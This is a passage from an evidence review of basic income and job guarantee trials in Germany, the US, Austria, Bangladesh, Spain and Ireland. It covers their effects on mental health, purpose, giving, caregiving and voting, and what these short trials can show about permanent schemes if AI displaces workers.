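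Attrition is a greater concern for the surveys after the payments ended. At 18 months, 100 of the 107 recipients answered, but only 1,105 of the 1,580 controls (70%) did. Bohmann and colleagues found that the controls who missed surveys had started out with similar scores to the rest, but this doesn't show whether their lives later got better or worse. For missing answers to explain the whole 18-month gain, the missing controls would need to have improved by about 1.1 SD since the first survey, while the controls who answered became slightly worse off. That is very unlikely, though missing answers could have made the gain look larger than it was.

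### How the results compare with other evidence

Most other American trials had results similar to the OpenResearch study's. Baby's First Years, the trial with low-income new mothers, paid 400 of them the full amount and 600 the token sum. *Cash Transfers and Their Effect on Maternal and Young Children's Health* (Duncan, Magnuson and colleagues, 2025) found no effect on the mothers' anxiety or depression over four years of payments, with a margin of error narrow enough to make a sizeable benefit unlikely. The payments began before the pandemic and lasted longer than in either of the two main trials, but they were much smaller.

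Miller and colleagues review the other large American trials. The Compton Pledge had no significant effect on mental health. In Chelsea, recipients reported no better mental health than the control group, although hospital records later showed that they made fewer visits, notably for alcohol and drug problems. Recipients in Los Angeles reported worse mental health, but so many people dropped out of that trial that the result is hard to trust. Landry (2024) reviewed guaranteed income pilots lasting nine months to three years and found only limited signs of better mental health.

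Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini studied Swedish lottery winners, who received much larger sums. According to Bohmann and colleagues' summary, winning $100,000 or more did not improve mental health, and it raised long-run life satisfaction by only 0.034 SD per $100,000. The German recipients got roughly $50,000 in total, and their general life satisfaction rose by 0.351 SD, which is about twenty times as large an effect per dollar.

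That comparison makes the lottery's effect look too small, because winners can spread a prize over decades. Golosov and colleagues' model of American winners implies that people use about $4,600 a year of a $100,000 prize, compared with about $15,700 a year from the German payments. In proportion to yearly income, the German effect is about three times as large as the Swedish one. The German result still stands out, although the conversion is rough and applies an American estimate to Swedish winners.

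It is also larger than the typical result in poorer countries, where one would expect money to matter more. A meta-analysis by McGuire, Kaiser and Bach-Mortensen pooled many studies of cash transfers in low- and middle-income countries and found that the payments, usually small in absolute terms, improved mental health by 0.07 SD and life satisfaction by 0.13 SD. Another meta-analysis, which Miller and colleagues cite, covers 72 trials with a median payment of $29 a month and finds a gain of about 0.1 SD in psychological wellbeing.

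The German pilot is thus the exception, but its result could still be right, since few trials have paid individuals so much for so long. A government should want to know why it worked before counting on the same gain.

### Why the German recipients might have gained more

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the German and American results, even though the German trial paid only 107 people. The German estimate for mental health has a 95% range of 0.16 to 0.45 SD, while the American results rule out effects above 0.03 SD. The German paid group is too small, however, to compare subgroups such as recipients with high and low incomes.

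The pandemic doesn't explain the gap well either. It may account for part of the American pattern, since extra cash may have relieved more stress in the first year of payments, from November 2020 to October 2021, when disruption was greatest. But the German payments began only a few months after the American ones, and the German gains were still present in 2024 and 2025.

Bohmann and colleagues suggest that recipients in the OpenResearch study may have lost some of the benefit by working less, because a job supports mental health in ways beyond pay. Any such loss would be small on average, because the payment reduced employment by only about 4 percentage points. Even if each person who stopped working had lost a full SD of mental health, a very severe harm, the average would have fallen by only 0.04 SD.

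Health insurance is another possible reason. Nearly all Germans are insured, while 29% of the American participants had no insurance at the start, so medical needs might have used up money that Germans could spend on improving their lives. If so, the Americans with the greatest unmet medical needs should have gained least. But the only subgroup for which Miller and colleagues estimated a gain in mental health was people who had skipped care because of its cost, though that estimate was not statistically significant. Most participants were also insured, so a gain confined to insured people should have shown up in the overall average.

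Disappointment in the control group is harder to rule out, because German volunteers knew what they might win. The American letters mentioned only "$50 per month or more", partly to avoid disappointing the control group.

The controls' disappointment at losing the draw could explain at most about a quarter of the gap in life satisfaction. Their life satisfaction fell by 0.114 SD after the first survey, while the recipients' rose by 0.312 SD. Disappointment probably explains less than a quarter, because Bohmann and colleagues found a similar fall among Germans who had never entered the draw, using a long-running national survey, the German Socio-Economic Panel.

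The evidence on mental health is weaker, because the comparison with the national survey covers satisfaction but not the WHO-5 or the stress scale. The controls' mental health hardly changed. But the first survey took place in the months before spring 2021, when Germany was in lockdown, so one might have expected everyone's mood to improve afterwards. If it did improve elsewhere, disappointment could have held down the controls' scores.

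Recipients might also have given more positive answers to help the cause, because the charity that paid them campaigns for basic income. As a precaution, the charity invited equal numbers of supporters and opponents of basic income to the first survey, according to the pilot's *Supplementary Material for “Cash Transfers, Mental Health, and Agency”* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025). The researchers also left out 15 further recipients who had agreed to talk to journalists about their experience.

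At the end of the payments, recipients were no more in favor of basic income than controls, which suggests they were not trying to promote it. Their answers about work also matched official records. This is reassuring, but people who report their jobs accurately may still overstate their happiness, and there are no equivalent records of mood to check their answers against. The team also had too few hair samples to measure stress hormones, so it had no physical evidence to compare with the questionnaires.

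Another possible explanation is the size of the payments, which raised income by about 62% for the average German recipient and 40% for the average American household. If mental health had improved in proportion to the increase, the American gain would have been about 0.2 SD, but it was close to zero. Payment size could explain that result on its own only if smaller increases do almost nothing and larger ones do a great deal.

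Bohmann and colleagues put more weight on who controlled the money. German recipients had it to themselves, while American recipients usually shared it with a household. *Income Shocks and Intrahousehold Dynamics* (Rhodes, Broockman and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this explanation from the OpenResearch study. Recipients gave more to friends and family, and other household members earned about $1,700 a year less, equal to 15% of the extra money. Recipients gained little more say in household decisions.

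There is also some evidence against this explanation. By the last survey during the payments, about a third of the German participants were living with someone else, yet the average gain had not shrunk. A more direct test would compare American recipients who lived alone with control group members who also lived alone. Miller and colleagues split their mental health results by insurance, income, skipped care, age, health and state, but not by whether people lived alone.

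The German recipients also had more opportunity to save, since nearly all had jobs and most of their basic needs were covered. They saved €447 a month more than the control group, or about €16,000 over three years if they kept all of it. In the OpenResearch study, savings and debts both rose and net worth did not change. Savings may explain why the German gains outlasted the payments, since recipients could still draw on part of the money 18 months later. Bohmann and colleagues conclude that a time-limited programme could bring lasting benefits. They may be right, but their evidence comes from people who could afford to save.

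The trials cannot separate the effects of payment size, individual control and savings, because the two groups of recipients differed in all three.

### Getting used to the money

Both teams observed what looks like adaptation, in which people get used to a lasting improvement and feel no better than they did before it. In the German pilot, it mainly affected satisfaction with income. Six months into the payments, recipients' satisfaction with their income was 0.68 SD above the controls'. By the end of the payments the gap had fallen to 0.35 SD, and afterward it was no longer statistically significant. Gains in mental health and general life satisfaction lasted much better, perhaps because recipients had used the money to change how they lived. For example, they slept an estimated one to two and a half hours more a week, although only the higher estimate is statistically significant. The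 American recipients slept no more than before.

A falling score can also mean that people have changed how they use the scale. Suppose someone rates their satisfaction with their income at 5 out of 10 before the payments, 8 after six months and 6 after two years. They may be less content than they were at six months, which is adaptation. Or they may be just as content but now have friends who own homes, and reserve 8 for people in that position. In that case the survey understates the benefit at two years.

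One way to tell these apart is to ask participants at every survey to rate the life of the same fictional person. If their ratings of that person fall over time, their standards have probably risen. Researchers can also ask about events that people can count, because the answers depend less on what each person thinks an 8 means. Miller and colleagues asked on how many of the past 30 days participants' mental health had been good, and they can rule out an improvement of even 1%. But people's idea of a good day may also shift, so counting days doesn't fully solve the problem.

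Their findings on food are more informative because the survey questions cover concrete hardships, such as skipping meals for lack of money. Recipients reported far fewer of these than the control group in the first year, but no fewer by the end of the payments. Recipients' circumstances seem to have become harder again while the money was still arriving. Getting used to the money or using a rating scale differently can't explain the change, because neither affects whether someone skipped a meal. Miller and colleagues suggest that higher rents and debt payments, growing pressure to share the money and the approaching end of the payments may all have contributed.

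## Purpose and the non-financial benefits of work

Purpose in life is the sense that one's life has direction and that what one does matters. It is central to many arguments about a world with little paid work. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, a 2026 review by Chan, Bales and colleagues at Google DeepMind, reports that 67% of respondents in a US poll said people need jobs to have purpose and dignity.

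### How researchers measure purpose

The psychologist Carol Ryff developed the best-known detailed scales, which cover six parts of living well: purpose in life, autonomy, personal growth, self-acceptance, good relationships and the ability to manage one's surroundings. Respondents rate how far they agree with several statements about each part, and researchers add up the answers. Large surveys often lack room for these scales and instead ask one question about how meaningful people find their lives.

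A single question is quicker, but its answers contain more random error, because a misreading or a passing thought has no other answers to offset it. The error does not bias the comparison between randomised groups. It does widen the spread of answers, which makes the same gain look smaller in SD units:

measured effect = true effect × √reliability

Reliability is the share of variation in answers that reflects real differences between people. If reliability were 0.6, a true gain of 0.32 SD would appear as 0.25 SD.

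Purpose and mood can change differently because worthwhile activities are often tiring or dull. Chan and colleagues cite meta-analyses that link retirement to a small loss of purpose and meaning, although people who leave low-status or physically demanding jobs often gain purpose. Even so, over 90% of American retirees in large surveys are satisfied with their lives. Some research finds that unemployed people's days feel about as pleasant as employed people's, since leisure replaces work that many don't enjoy, but that unemployed people are much less satisfied with their lives.

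### Two accounts of why unemployment hurts

In the early 1930s the social psychologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian factory settlement where most residents had lost their jobs when the only factory closed. One woman told them she wanted to go back, and "not only for the money". Jahoda later argued that a job has a manifest benefit, which is pay, and five latent benefits that people get without seeking them: time structure, social contact, status, regular activity and collective purpose. Collective purpose means sharing goals that go beyond one's own, so it is narrower than purpose in life. A novelist working alone might have a strong sense of purpose in life but little collective purpose.

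The psychologist David Fryer replied that most of the harm of unemployment comes from losing income. He argued that money worries limit what people can do and make it hard to plan, and that this loss of control causes the distress. If he is right, a reliable income from cash payments should repair most of the harm, whereas Jahoda's account predicts that people with the same income and no job would still lack five things they used to get from work.

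Creed and Macintyre tested both accounts in a survey of unemployed Australians. Chan and colleagues report that financial strain was the strongest predictor of poor wellbeing, which supports Fryer's account, and that status, time structure and collective purpose also predicted wellbeing, but social contact and regular activity did not. The survey covered only one point in time, so it can't show whether empty days caused unhappiness or resulted from it.

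Other studies suggest that unemployed people lose social contact partly because they have less money. Across Europe, they do not necessarily see less of friends and family, and when they drop out of clubs and paid outings, financial hardship seems to be the main reason.

The evidence for status is more striking. A German study followed unemployed people as they reached retirement age and became pensioners. Their life satisfaction rose significantly, although their income and daily routine barely changed. Chan and colleagues attribute this to escaping the expectation that an able-bodied adult should have a job. Fryer could answer that a pension is also more secure than unemployment benefit and ends the pressure to apply for work.

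### What the cash trials asked

The German pilot measured purpose with one question about how meaningful participants found their lives, on a scale from 1 to 11. Bohmann and colleagues report a gain of 0.250 SD during the payments, with a 95% range of about 0.08 to 0.42. Eighteen months after the last payment, the gain was 0.314 SD.

This result is less secure than the gains in mental health and life satisfaction. Recipients' sense of purpose started 0.13 SD below that of the controls, and comparing the groups' scores directly gives a gain of only 0.122 SD, which chance could explain. More than half of the adjusted gain came from a 0.134 SD fall among the controls, while recipients rose by 0.116 SD. The team's comparison with the national survey did not cover purpose, so disappointment among the controls could explain part of the result.

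The same trial provides some support for Fryer's account. Recipients rated their autonomy, or how far they felt in charge of their own lives, 0.32 SD higher than controls did. When asked to describe the money's effects in their own words, 72% of recipients mentioned financial security and 25% mentioned greater freedom of choice.

The OpenResearch study reported results on mental health, mood and life satisfaction but not on purpose in life, so there is no American estimate to compare with the German one. Its closest finding, that recipients came to value work more than the control group did, is about attitudes to jobs rather than purpose. The American city pilots had no common measure of purpose either. Some measured related ideas, such as hope or the feeling of mattering to other people, but a person can be hopeful about the future without finding their current activities worthwhile.

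None of these trials tests Jahoda's theory well, because most recipients who had jobs kept them. The few Americans who stopped working because of the payment did so by choice, and they could look for another job if they missed the old one.

### The Marienthal job guarantee

Ninety years after Jahoda's study, Austria's public employment service offered a job to every long-term unemployed person in Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal. The scheme ran from October 2020 to March 2024 on a budget of €7.4 million, and Kasy and Lehner (2025) evaluated it in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*. Residents qualified after nine months without work. They first had about eight weeks of training and counselling, then got help finding an ordinary job, with a wage subsidy for the employer. Those who found none could join a new social enterprise that did childcare, gardening, carpentry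 and renovation. Staff fitted the hours and tasks to people's health and family duties, and participants could propose projects, such as a furniture workshop. The jobs paid at least the minimum set by collective bargaining, around €1,500 a month.

Participants could lose their benefits for skipping the training but not for turning down the job offer, and nobody turned it down. By the end, 112 people had qualified and 80 of them had found work, 45 in the social enterprise and 35 with ordinary employers.

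For the randomised part of the evaluation, Kasy and Lehner paired the first 62 participants by similar age, education, health and work history, then randomly chose who in each pair would start first. The early group began jobs in December 2020 and the late group in April 2021, so a survey in February 2021 could compare people in work with people still waiting. By then the early group's average income was about €1,280 a month, against €888 in the late group.

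The survey included a questionnaire, based on Jahoda's theory, that covers the five latent benefits of work and financial strain. Kasy and Lehner rescaled each part to run from 0 to 1, where higher scores are better.

| Part of the questionnaire | Gain from starting early | Probability of so large a gain by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Less financial strain | 0.20 | 0.3% |
| Social recognition (status) | 0.14 | 3% |
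| Activity | 0.11 | 6% |
| Social interaction | 0.09 | 12% |
| Collective purpose | 0.06 | 16% |
| Time structure | 0.05 | 17% |
| Average of all six | 0.11 | 0.1% |

Every part improved, and the average gain is very unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence on individual parts is thin because only 43 people answered. The reported probabilities also come from a one-sided test, which looks only for gains. The usual two-sided test would roughly double them, leaving financial strain as the only part to pass the 5% threshold. *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026), a policy brief by Kasy and Lehner for Economics for Inclusive Prosperity, also describes large improvements in time structure, social contact and collective purpose, but the randomised comparison is too small to support a claim about each of these separately.

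Among the other questions about social life, scores on one item about contacts improved a great deal, while the reported number of contacts and the size of people's social networks hardly changed. General wellbeing improved, but symptoms of anxiety and depression did not change significantly.

Nearly a third of the total gain came from reduced financial strain, the only part of the questionnaire that concerns money. Some of the gain in the other parts could also be due to money, since the early group had €392 a month more to live on. The experiment therefore shows that a paid job helped, but it does not separate the effect of the pay from that of the work.

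Kasy and Lehner also surveyed similar unemployed people in three nearby towns. In February 2022, with both groups in the scheme, participants scored 0.13 higher on the questionnaire than people in those towns, so the benefits seem to have lasted at least a year. Only 30% of the people approached in the other towns answered, compared with 77% in Gramatneusiedl, and those who answered may have differed from those who didn't. In the 2021 survey, the late group already rated their social status higher than people in the other towns did, although their incomes were the same and their jobs had not begun. The prospect of a job, or the training, may have raised it.

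The scheme's net cost was lower than its budget because most participants would otherwise have received unemployment benefits. Over the whole period, public spending per person was €1,092 a month in Gramatneusiedl and €850 in the comparison towns, a difference of €242. Up to December 2022 the difference was €388, about the same as the €390 gain in participants' incomes. The 2026 brief, which also counts taxes and the social enterprise's revenue, gives a less favourable result, with a net cost of about €220 a month and an income gain of €153. On those figures, the scheme breaks even only if participants value the job at €67 or more a month beyond its pay.

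The comparison with other towns showed no sign that the guaranteed jobs displaced ordinary ones. Long-term unemployment fell by about 1.5 percentage points, to below 1% of the working-age population, and short-term unemployment did not rise.

### Paid work compared with equal cash

*The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) separated pay from work by giving some people the money alone. The researchers recruited 745 Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh, where refugees have no legal right to work, and randomly assigned blocks of the camps to three groups for eight weeks. All three groups answered a short weekly survey, for which the control group received 50 taka a week (about $0.60) and the cash group 450 taka (about $5.30), enough to at least double what a person could consume. The work group earned the same 450 taka for working an average of three days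 a week.

Four times a day, workers recorded what their neighbours were doing, using picture sheets that people who could not read could fill in. The job took about two and a half hours a day. Hussam and her co-authors told workers that accurate records would help aid organisations plan services. Each week, at least 98% of workers completed the work.

The main outcome was an index of depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth, social contact, sense of control and feelings of stability. Work improved the index by 0.21 and cash by 0.06, though the effect of cash could be due to chance. If the difference measures the value of the work itself, about 70% of the job's benefit came from something other than pay. Life satisfaction was the exception, rising significantly in both groups. Workers also reported fewer days of illness and did better on tests of memory and arithmetic, where it is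 harder to give answers that please an interviewer.

At the end of the study, Hussam and colleagues offered workers another week of work and found the lowest wage they would accept. About two thirds were willing to work for nothing. Of these, 77%, or roughly half of all the workers, would do so even if they had to turn down 200 taka for an easier activity.

Jahoda's list does not explain this very well. The researchers found little evidence that the social side of the job or its usefulness to the community produced the benefit, and the job did not change how people spent the rest of their day. The clearest change was that workers felt more valuable to their families. But the team had not randomised these features, so it could not rule any of them out.

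### How far the results apply to office workers

Participants in the Marienthal scheme had on average been unemployed for about four and a half of the previous ten years, and about 30% had a health condition or disability on record. A worker whose office job AI has just replaced would usually have a recent work history, more savings and more contacts. The guaranteed wage was less than half the municipality's average of €3,308 a month. For someone who had been out of work for years, the job brought more money and recognition. An accountant who had earned the average wage might see the same job as a demotion. The improvements in recognition and financial strain, the two largest in the table, could then shrink or reverse.

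The refugees' circumstances are even further removed from those of an unemployed office worker in Munich or Dallas, who can take a course, join a club or look after a grandchild. The refugees had fled mass violence, 78% of them screened positive for depression, and the law and military checkpoints kept most of them from finding other work. Few had much to do, and they reported about eight hours of leisure a day, including naps and sitting idle. Hussam and colleagues warn against applying their estimates to other settings and other kinds of work.

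The evidence is therefore better on whether work has value beyond pay than on how much value it has. Estimates could be either too high or too low for office workers. These workers have more ways to fill their time, which should reduce the loss from not working, but many have built their identity around a career, which should increase it.

Chan and colleagues cite British research in which unemployment did less psychological harm to people whose partners, households or regional peers were also out of work. The stigma of unemployment might fade if AI displaced most workers, but if it displaced only some, they would still live among neighbours with jobs, as the Marienthal participants did.

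### People who don't need a job

Chan and colleagues look for further evidence among people who already live without an ordinary job or don't need one. In one study, wellbeing changed little for about 70% of retirees, dipped and recovered for 25%, and improved steadily for 5%. But the 20% to 30% of retirees who feel they had no choice about retiring fare much worse, more like unemployed people. Early retirement also speeds up the decline of memory and other mental abilities. Retirees are an imperfect guide to younger displaced workers because society regards retirement as earned leisure.

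The Gulf states have long offered their citizens state jobs on a large scale, and in 2001 most of these states employed more than 60% of their working citizens in the public sector. Public employees in Arab countries report being happier than private ones, but their jobs have also been more secure and better paid, with lighter workloads, so the comparison is weak evidence about the value of work itself. Many young people stayed unemployed while they waited for a public job. After oil prices collapsed in 2014, governments struggled to move citizens into private work, and some responded to protests over subsidy cuts with repression. Chan and colleagues take this as a warning about depending on the state for a livelihood, which applies to cash payments too.

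Studies of lottery winners provide the best evidence that people want more from work than money. In studies from the United States and Sweden, 85% to 89% of winners kept working. In one American study, the average prize was $7.2 million in 2026 dollars, and $5.2 million among those who kept working. Winners were more likely to keep working if work was central to their identity or their job was rewarding. Many Swedish winners used the money to take a few weeks of unpaid leave or cut their hours, which fits the modest falls in earnings in the tax records. But these winners kept jobs they already had and often liked. Their choice suggests that displaced workers would miss their jobs, but it can't show how well cash would make up for the loss.

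### Whether cash alone is enough

From this evidence Chan and colleagues conclude that purely material measures such as UBI are "valuable but highly insufficient". They argue that cash does not provide the latent benefits of work, can make people dependent, and does nothing about the social expectation to have a job. They did not review the basic income trials, on the grounds that most participants still work or need to. Leaving out those trials is sensible for studying life without work, but it means their conclusion about cash is inferred from other groups.

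In the German pilot, cash alone raised recipients' sense of purpose, but nearly all of them had jobs. The pilot therefore suggests only that money can add purpose for people who already work. This doesn't necessarily contradict Chan and colleagues, who are concerned with people who have lost their jobs. Only one experiment described here, in the Bangladeshi camps, gave such people either cash or equally paid work, and its result supports Chan and colleagues' view.

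Kasy, who worked on both the German pilot and the Marienthal study, and Lehner argue in an Economics for Inclusive Prosperity brief that the two policies suit different people. Basic income would give the wider population security and autonomy, while guaranteed jobs would restore recognition, structure and social contact to the long-term unemployed. The results fit this argument, but neither trial tested it. The German pilot excluded people on long-term unemployment benefit, and the Marienthal scheme did not offer anyone cash instead of a job. The long-term unemployed might have gained as much from an extra €392 a month with no work attached, and the German recipients might have turned down a guaranteed job.

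Displaced office workers also fall between the two groups the brief distinguishes, because they have a work history like the German recipients but are jobless like the Marienthal participants. The most useful findings for them may be those about choice. Chan and colleagues report that mothers who stayed at home but wanted a job fared worse than mothers who had jobs but wanted to be at home. People who retire voluntarily also do better than those who had to stop working. The Marienthal jobs were voluntary too, so the results might not carry over to a scheme that required people to accept a job in order to receive income support.

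## Giving, care and civic life

People who work less for pay could regain some of the purpose and recognition of a job by looking after relatives, running a youth club or campaigning for a cause. Supporters of cash payments often hope that recipients will do more of this, which would also benefit their relatives and neighbours. Researchers can measure the money recipients give to others, their unpaid care, their volunteering, and their civic or political participation.

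| Contribution | How researchers record it | What they tend to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Money given to others | Survey questions about gifts, loans and donations | Small sums that people forget, and most sharing within a household |
| Unpaid care | Time diaries, or questions about a typical week | The quality of the care |
| Volunteering | Time diaries, or questions about a typical week | Occasional work, and informal help that people don't think of as volunteering |
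| Civic and political participation | Voter files and survey questions | Much local activity, such as going to a residents' meeting |

Voter files are official lists of registered voters that show whether each person voted in an election, but not for whom. Researchers who match participants to these files do not have to rely on people to remember whether they voted or to admit that they did not.

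Time diaries also depend less on memory than questions about a typical week do, but they cover few days. Participants in the OpenResearch study kept them two days a month, and from May 2021 in only seven months of the year. Someone who volunteered one Saturday a month would have recorded it less than once a year on average. The average across thousands of diaries should still be about right, but it will be noisy, so a modest rise in volunteering could go undetected.

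People often look after someone while doing something else, which makes time spent on care hard to measure. Vivalt and colleagues divided overlapping time equally, so they counted an hour of cooking while minding a child as half an hour of each. Counting both activities in full gave similar results.

### Where the extra time went

Recipients in the OpenResearch study worked 1.4 fewer hours a week and spent most of that time on leisure. Economists and other forecasters had predicted, on average, that recipients would spend 4.8 more hours a week on leisure with other people and 3.2 more on leisure alone. The actual increases were about 0.9 and 0.5 hours, and neither is statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Recipients also spent somewhat more time on non-commuting travel, and about six more minutes a day on activities they recorded as "other".

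Vivalt and colleagues can rule out even small changes in time spent on childcare, where one might most expect a change because more than half of the participants lived with children. Time spent caring for other people and time spent on community engagement, which the app recorded as separate categories, did not change significantly. Participants also recorded who they were with. Time with friends, with children and alone hardly changed, and the only difference that stood out before correction was less time with "my boss".

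Measuring only hours of care can miss changes in its quality. *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children* (Krause, Rhodes and colleagues, 2025) found that parents who received $1,000 a month spent more on their children and reported supervising them more closely. They also reported more stress and developmental difficulties in their children, perhaps because they were watching them more carefully. The children's education did not improve substantially. Parents may have given better care in the same number of hours, but the evidence for this is their own reports.

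The German pilot asked participants to estimate their weekly hours in nine categories instead of keeping diaries. Recipients reported spending 9.8 hours a week with friends and controls 8.5, a difference of 1.3 hours (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.4). Bohmann and colleagues treat this result as exploratory and did not correct it for the number of tests. With nine categories, the usual correction would require a p-value below about 0.6% for the strongest result, and the p-value for time with friends is 1.4%. After adjusting for differences at the start, the team estimated a gain of slightly more than two hours, so an increase in time with friends is plausible but uncertain.

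German recipients volunteered for about 1.3 hours a week and controls for a little under one. The 0.4-hour difference would be a large proportional rise, but it could be due to chance. A trial of this size could reliably detect only a rise of about 0.7 hours or more, three quarters of the control group's average. Time with family rose by 0.75 hours, which is similarly uncertain, and the question did not separate caring for relatives from other time with them.

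### Money passed on

The evidence on giving money is stronger. In the German pilot, people in the control group gave about €62 a month to charities, family and friends. Recipients gave about €92 more, an increase equal to 7% to 8% of the payment. More than four fifths of the increase went to family and friends and the rest to charities. When describing what the money had changed, 63% of recipients mentioned donations or support for other people.

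American recipients also gave more, but the amounts were smaller. According to OpenResearch's *Key Findings* (2024) on spending, support to others rose by $22 a month, or 26%. That is about 2% of the extra $950. The increase was $25 to $29 among households that started below twice the poverty line and $10, not statistically significant, among those above that level. The measure includes gifts to family and friends, loans and donations, but also alimony, which a court or an agreement requires.

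The gap between 2% and 8% probably exaggerates the difference in generosity. Most American recipients lived with other people, and money spent on a partner or child would mostly not count as support to others. Participants also under-reported their spending. The extra purchases and gifts they reported added up to only about 30% of the payments, but they saved so little that they must have spent far more. Vivalt and colleagues therefore recalculated the figures, assuming that all the missing money was spent. Even then, the category covering gifts, loans, donations and some debt payments took up only 8 cents of each dollar, compared with 4 cents in the uncorrected answers.

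Some recipients gave to people who had helped them earlier. One recipient, whom OpenResearch calls Zelda, had borrowed from her sister-in-law when the electricity company cut off her supply. Once the payments began, her sister-in-law and mother-in-law borrowed from her, and she told them not to worry about it. Many recipients said they were glad they could help, often for the first time, though some felt overwhelmed by the needs of people around them.

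### Voting and political attitudes

People with higher incomes vote more, and one explanation is that money gives them the time and security to take part. The OpenResearch study tested this with voter files and surveys. Broockman, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) report in *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* that the payments had no effect on political participation or engagement. The estimates are precise enough to rule out an effect as large as the turnout gap between richer and poorer Americans would suggest. Recipients' trust in government, support for democracy and partisan hostility did not change, and their policy preferences largely stayed the same.

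A few attitudes became slightly warmer. On a scale from 0 to 100, recipients rated both their own racial group and others about 2 points higher than the control group did, according to OpenResearch's *Key Findings* on political and social attitudes. They also thought a little better of their state's governor, who had nothing to do with the money. The researchers think this is probably because people in a better mood judge others more kindly.

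In interviews, almost all recipients said the money had not changed how politically active they were. Those who had become more active usually gave other reasons. One woman started going to events with a politically engaged friend she had met while volunteering at a health clinic. People who avoided politics mentioned anger, disillusionment and lack of energy, and $1,000 a month does little to relieve anger or disillusionment.

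These results come from privately funded payments. A payment from the government might affect voting more, because recipients could credit or blame politicians for it and would have a reason to defend it at the next election. Effects may also take a generation to appear. According to *Family Income and the Intergenerational Transmission of Voting Behavior*, a 2018 study of unconditional payments to American families, children from poorer homes became more likely to vote as adults, but their parents' turnout did not change.

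### Schemes that aimed at contribution

From November 2017 to October 2019, Barcelona's B-MINCOME pilot paid about 1,000 households in ten poor neighbourhoods a monthly grant that depended on their income and averaged around €500. It followed another 1,000 households as a control group. Some households also joined programmes on employment, social enterprise, housing or community participation. The scheme had four versions, which differed in whether households had to attend a programme and whether the city reduced the grant when their other income rose (Julià Cano, Riutort Isern and Laín, *Basic Income at Municipal Level*, 2023).

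Recipients in the community programme met in groups, and some trained as leaders. According to Martínez and Albors (2019), each group then designed a project around its members' needs and interests, working with neighbourhood organisations and existing services. The organisers also planned how the projects could continue afterwards.

Barcelona City Council's *Social incomes for the most vulnerable lead to greater satisfaction* (2021) credits the payments with greater life satisfaction, community participation and social cohesion. But some households had to attend the programme, so part of the rise in participation may be that attendance rather than activities people chose. The Young Foundation, a British research organisation, studied about 200 of the households and found better wellbeing but continuing money worries, according to Eichler's *Minimum ‘basic’ income trial reports mixed results*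 (2020).

B-MINCOME's design could in principle show whether compulsory attendance works better than voluntary attendance, which matters to any government considering conditions on income support, but the sample was small for that comparison. An even split of 1,000 households into four versions would put 250 in each, enough to reliably detect only differences of about 0.25 standard deviations or more between any two. The payments also ended a few months before the pandemic stopped most group activities, so it is hard to judge whether the projects could have lasted.

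Ireland's Basic Income for the Arts supported a contribution recipients already wanted to make. From 2022 it paid 2,000 artists and arts workers €325 a week for three years. The government chose them at random from more than 8,000 eligible applicants and surveyed a control group of about 1,000.

In 2025 the consultancy Alma Economics estimated for the Irish government that the scheme produced €1.39 of benefits for each euro of net public cost. The net cost was about €72 million, after extra tax revenue and savings on welfare payments. Almost €80 million of the roughly €100 million in benefits was the monetary value the consultants assigned to improvements in the artists' own wellbeing. They valued what audiences gained at about €17 million, or 24 cents per euro of net cost. The scheme's estimated benefits therefore exceeded its cost mainly because it made artists' lives better. That is a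 legitimate benefit, but any payment that made its recipients happier would count as beneficial under the same method, whether or not they did anything for other people.

### Why so little is known

Few trials have made contribution a main outcome. The OpenResearch team preregistered its analysis of time use, but the German results on giving and time are exploratory, and most American city pilots concentrated on work, money and health. B-MINCOME is an exception because a university institute separately studied its community programme, according to Urban Innovative Actions, the European Union programme that supported the pilot.

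Some pilots also recorded contribution under another category. Baltimore's, for example, counted unpaid household work as employment. If a recipient left a shop job to look after her father, she would count as employed before and after, so the results would show neither her lost wages nor the care he received. Asking about paid work and care separately would capture both changes.

A harder problem is that most trials pay people who don't know one another. Recipients in the OpenResearch study were scattered over 19 counties, and those in the German trial were spread across the whole country. A choir or a football team needs a dozen or more people who are free on the same evening, so one recipient can't start one if all her neighbours are at work. The diaries record only how individuals responded, so researchers would have to pay whole towns or neighbourhoods to learn whether clubs would grow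 or residents would become closer if most of them had more money and time.

### Whether leisure needs justifying

Vivalt and colleagues conclude that other productive activities did not make up for the work recipients gave up. Whether this counts against the payments depends on how much one values leisure.

One view is that free time needs no further justification. Some recipients chose to work less when they could have kept their hours and had more money to spend, which suggests that they valued the time more than the wages. Vivalt and colleagues ask policymakers to take that choice seriously, "given the kind of work available" to these participants. The loss in tax revenue was also modest, at about 4 cents for each dollar paid.

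The opposing view starts from the fact that taxpayers bear part of the cost when a public payment makes time off affordable, whereas an employee who takes an unpaid afternoon off bears it herself. The philosopher John Rawls argued that people who surf all day off Malibu should find a way to support themselves rather than draw on public funds. On this view, a government may ask for something in return, such as caring for a relative or coaching a team. It would have to decide which activities count and check that people do them, and people who volunteer for fear of losing their income may not be much help to a youth club.

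The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs, an advocate of basic income, replied to Rawls in 1991 that jobs are scarce and valuable. Someone who goes surfing leaves a job for another person who wants it, and Van Parijs thinks the surfer is owed a share of what that job is worth. His argument becomes stronger if AI makes jobs scarcer, because a surfer would then leave less paid work undone. Rawls's objection would still have some force as long as children and frail parents needed people to look after them.

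## What a short, partial trial cannot show about a permanent national scheme

The OpenResearch study used donated money to pay 1,000 people for three years, starting during a pandemic. A permanent national scheme would pay a whole population out of taxes, perhaps in an economy with far fewer jobs. These differences bias a forecast in different directions, so a ministry can't allow for them by adding a safety margin to the trial results.

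### How long the money lasts

One way to compare a short payment with a lasting one is to work out its present value, the lump sum that would fund the same payments if someone put it in the bank today:

present value = monthly payment × (1 − (1 + i)^−n) / i

Here i is the monthly interest rate and n is the number of payments. At 3% a year, i is 0.0025, and payments of $1,000 a month are worth about $34,000 today over three years (n = 36) and about $279,000 over forty years (n = 480), roughly eight times as much.

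That difference would matter a great deal if the permanent income hypothesis were right. This standard economic theory assumes that people spread extra money evenly over the rest of their lives. A 30-year-old who expected to live to 80 would then use about $110 a month from the three-year payment and about $900 a month from the forty-year one. They would use some of that money to work less, so a three-year trial would show only about an eighth of the fall in work that a lasting scheme would cause.

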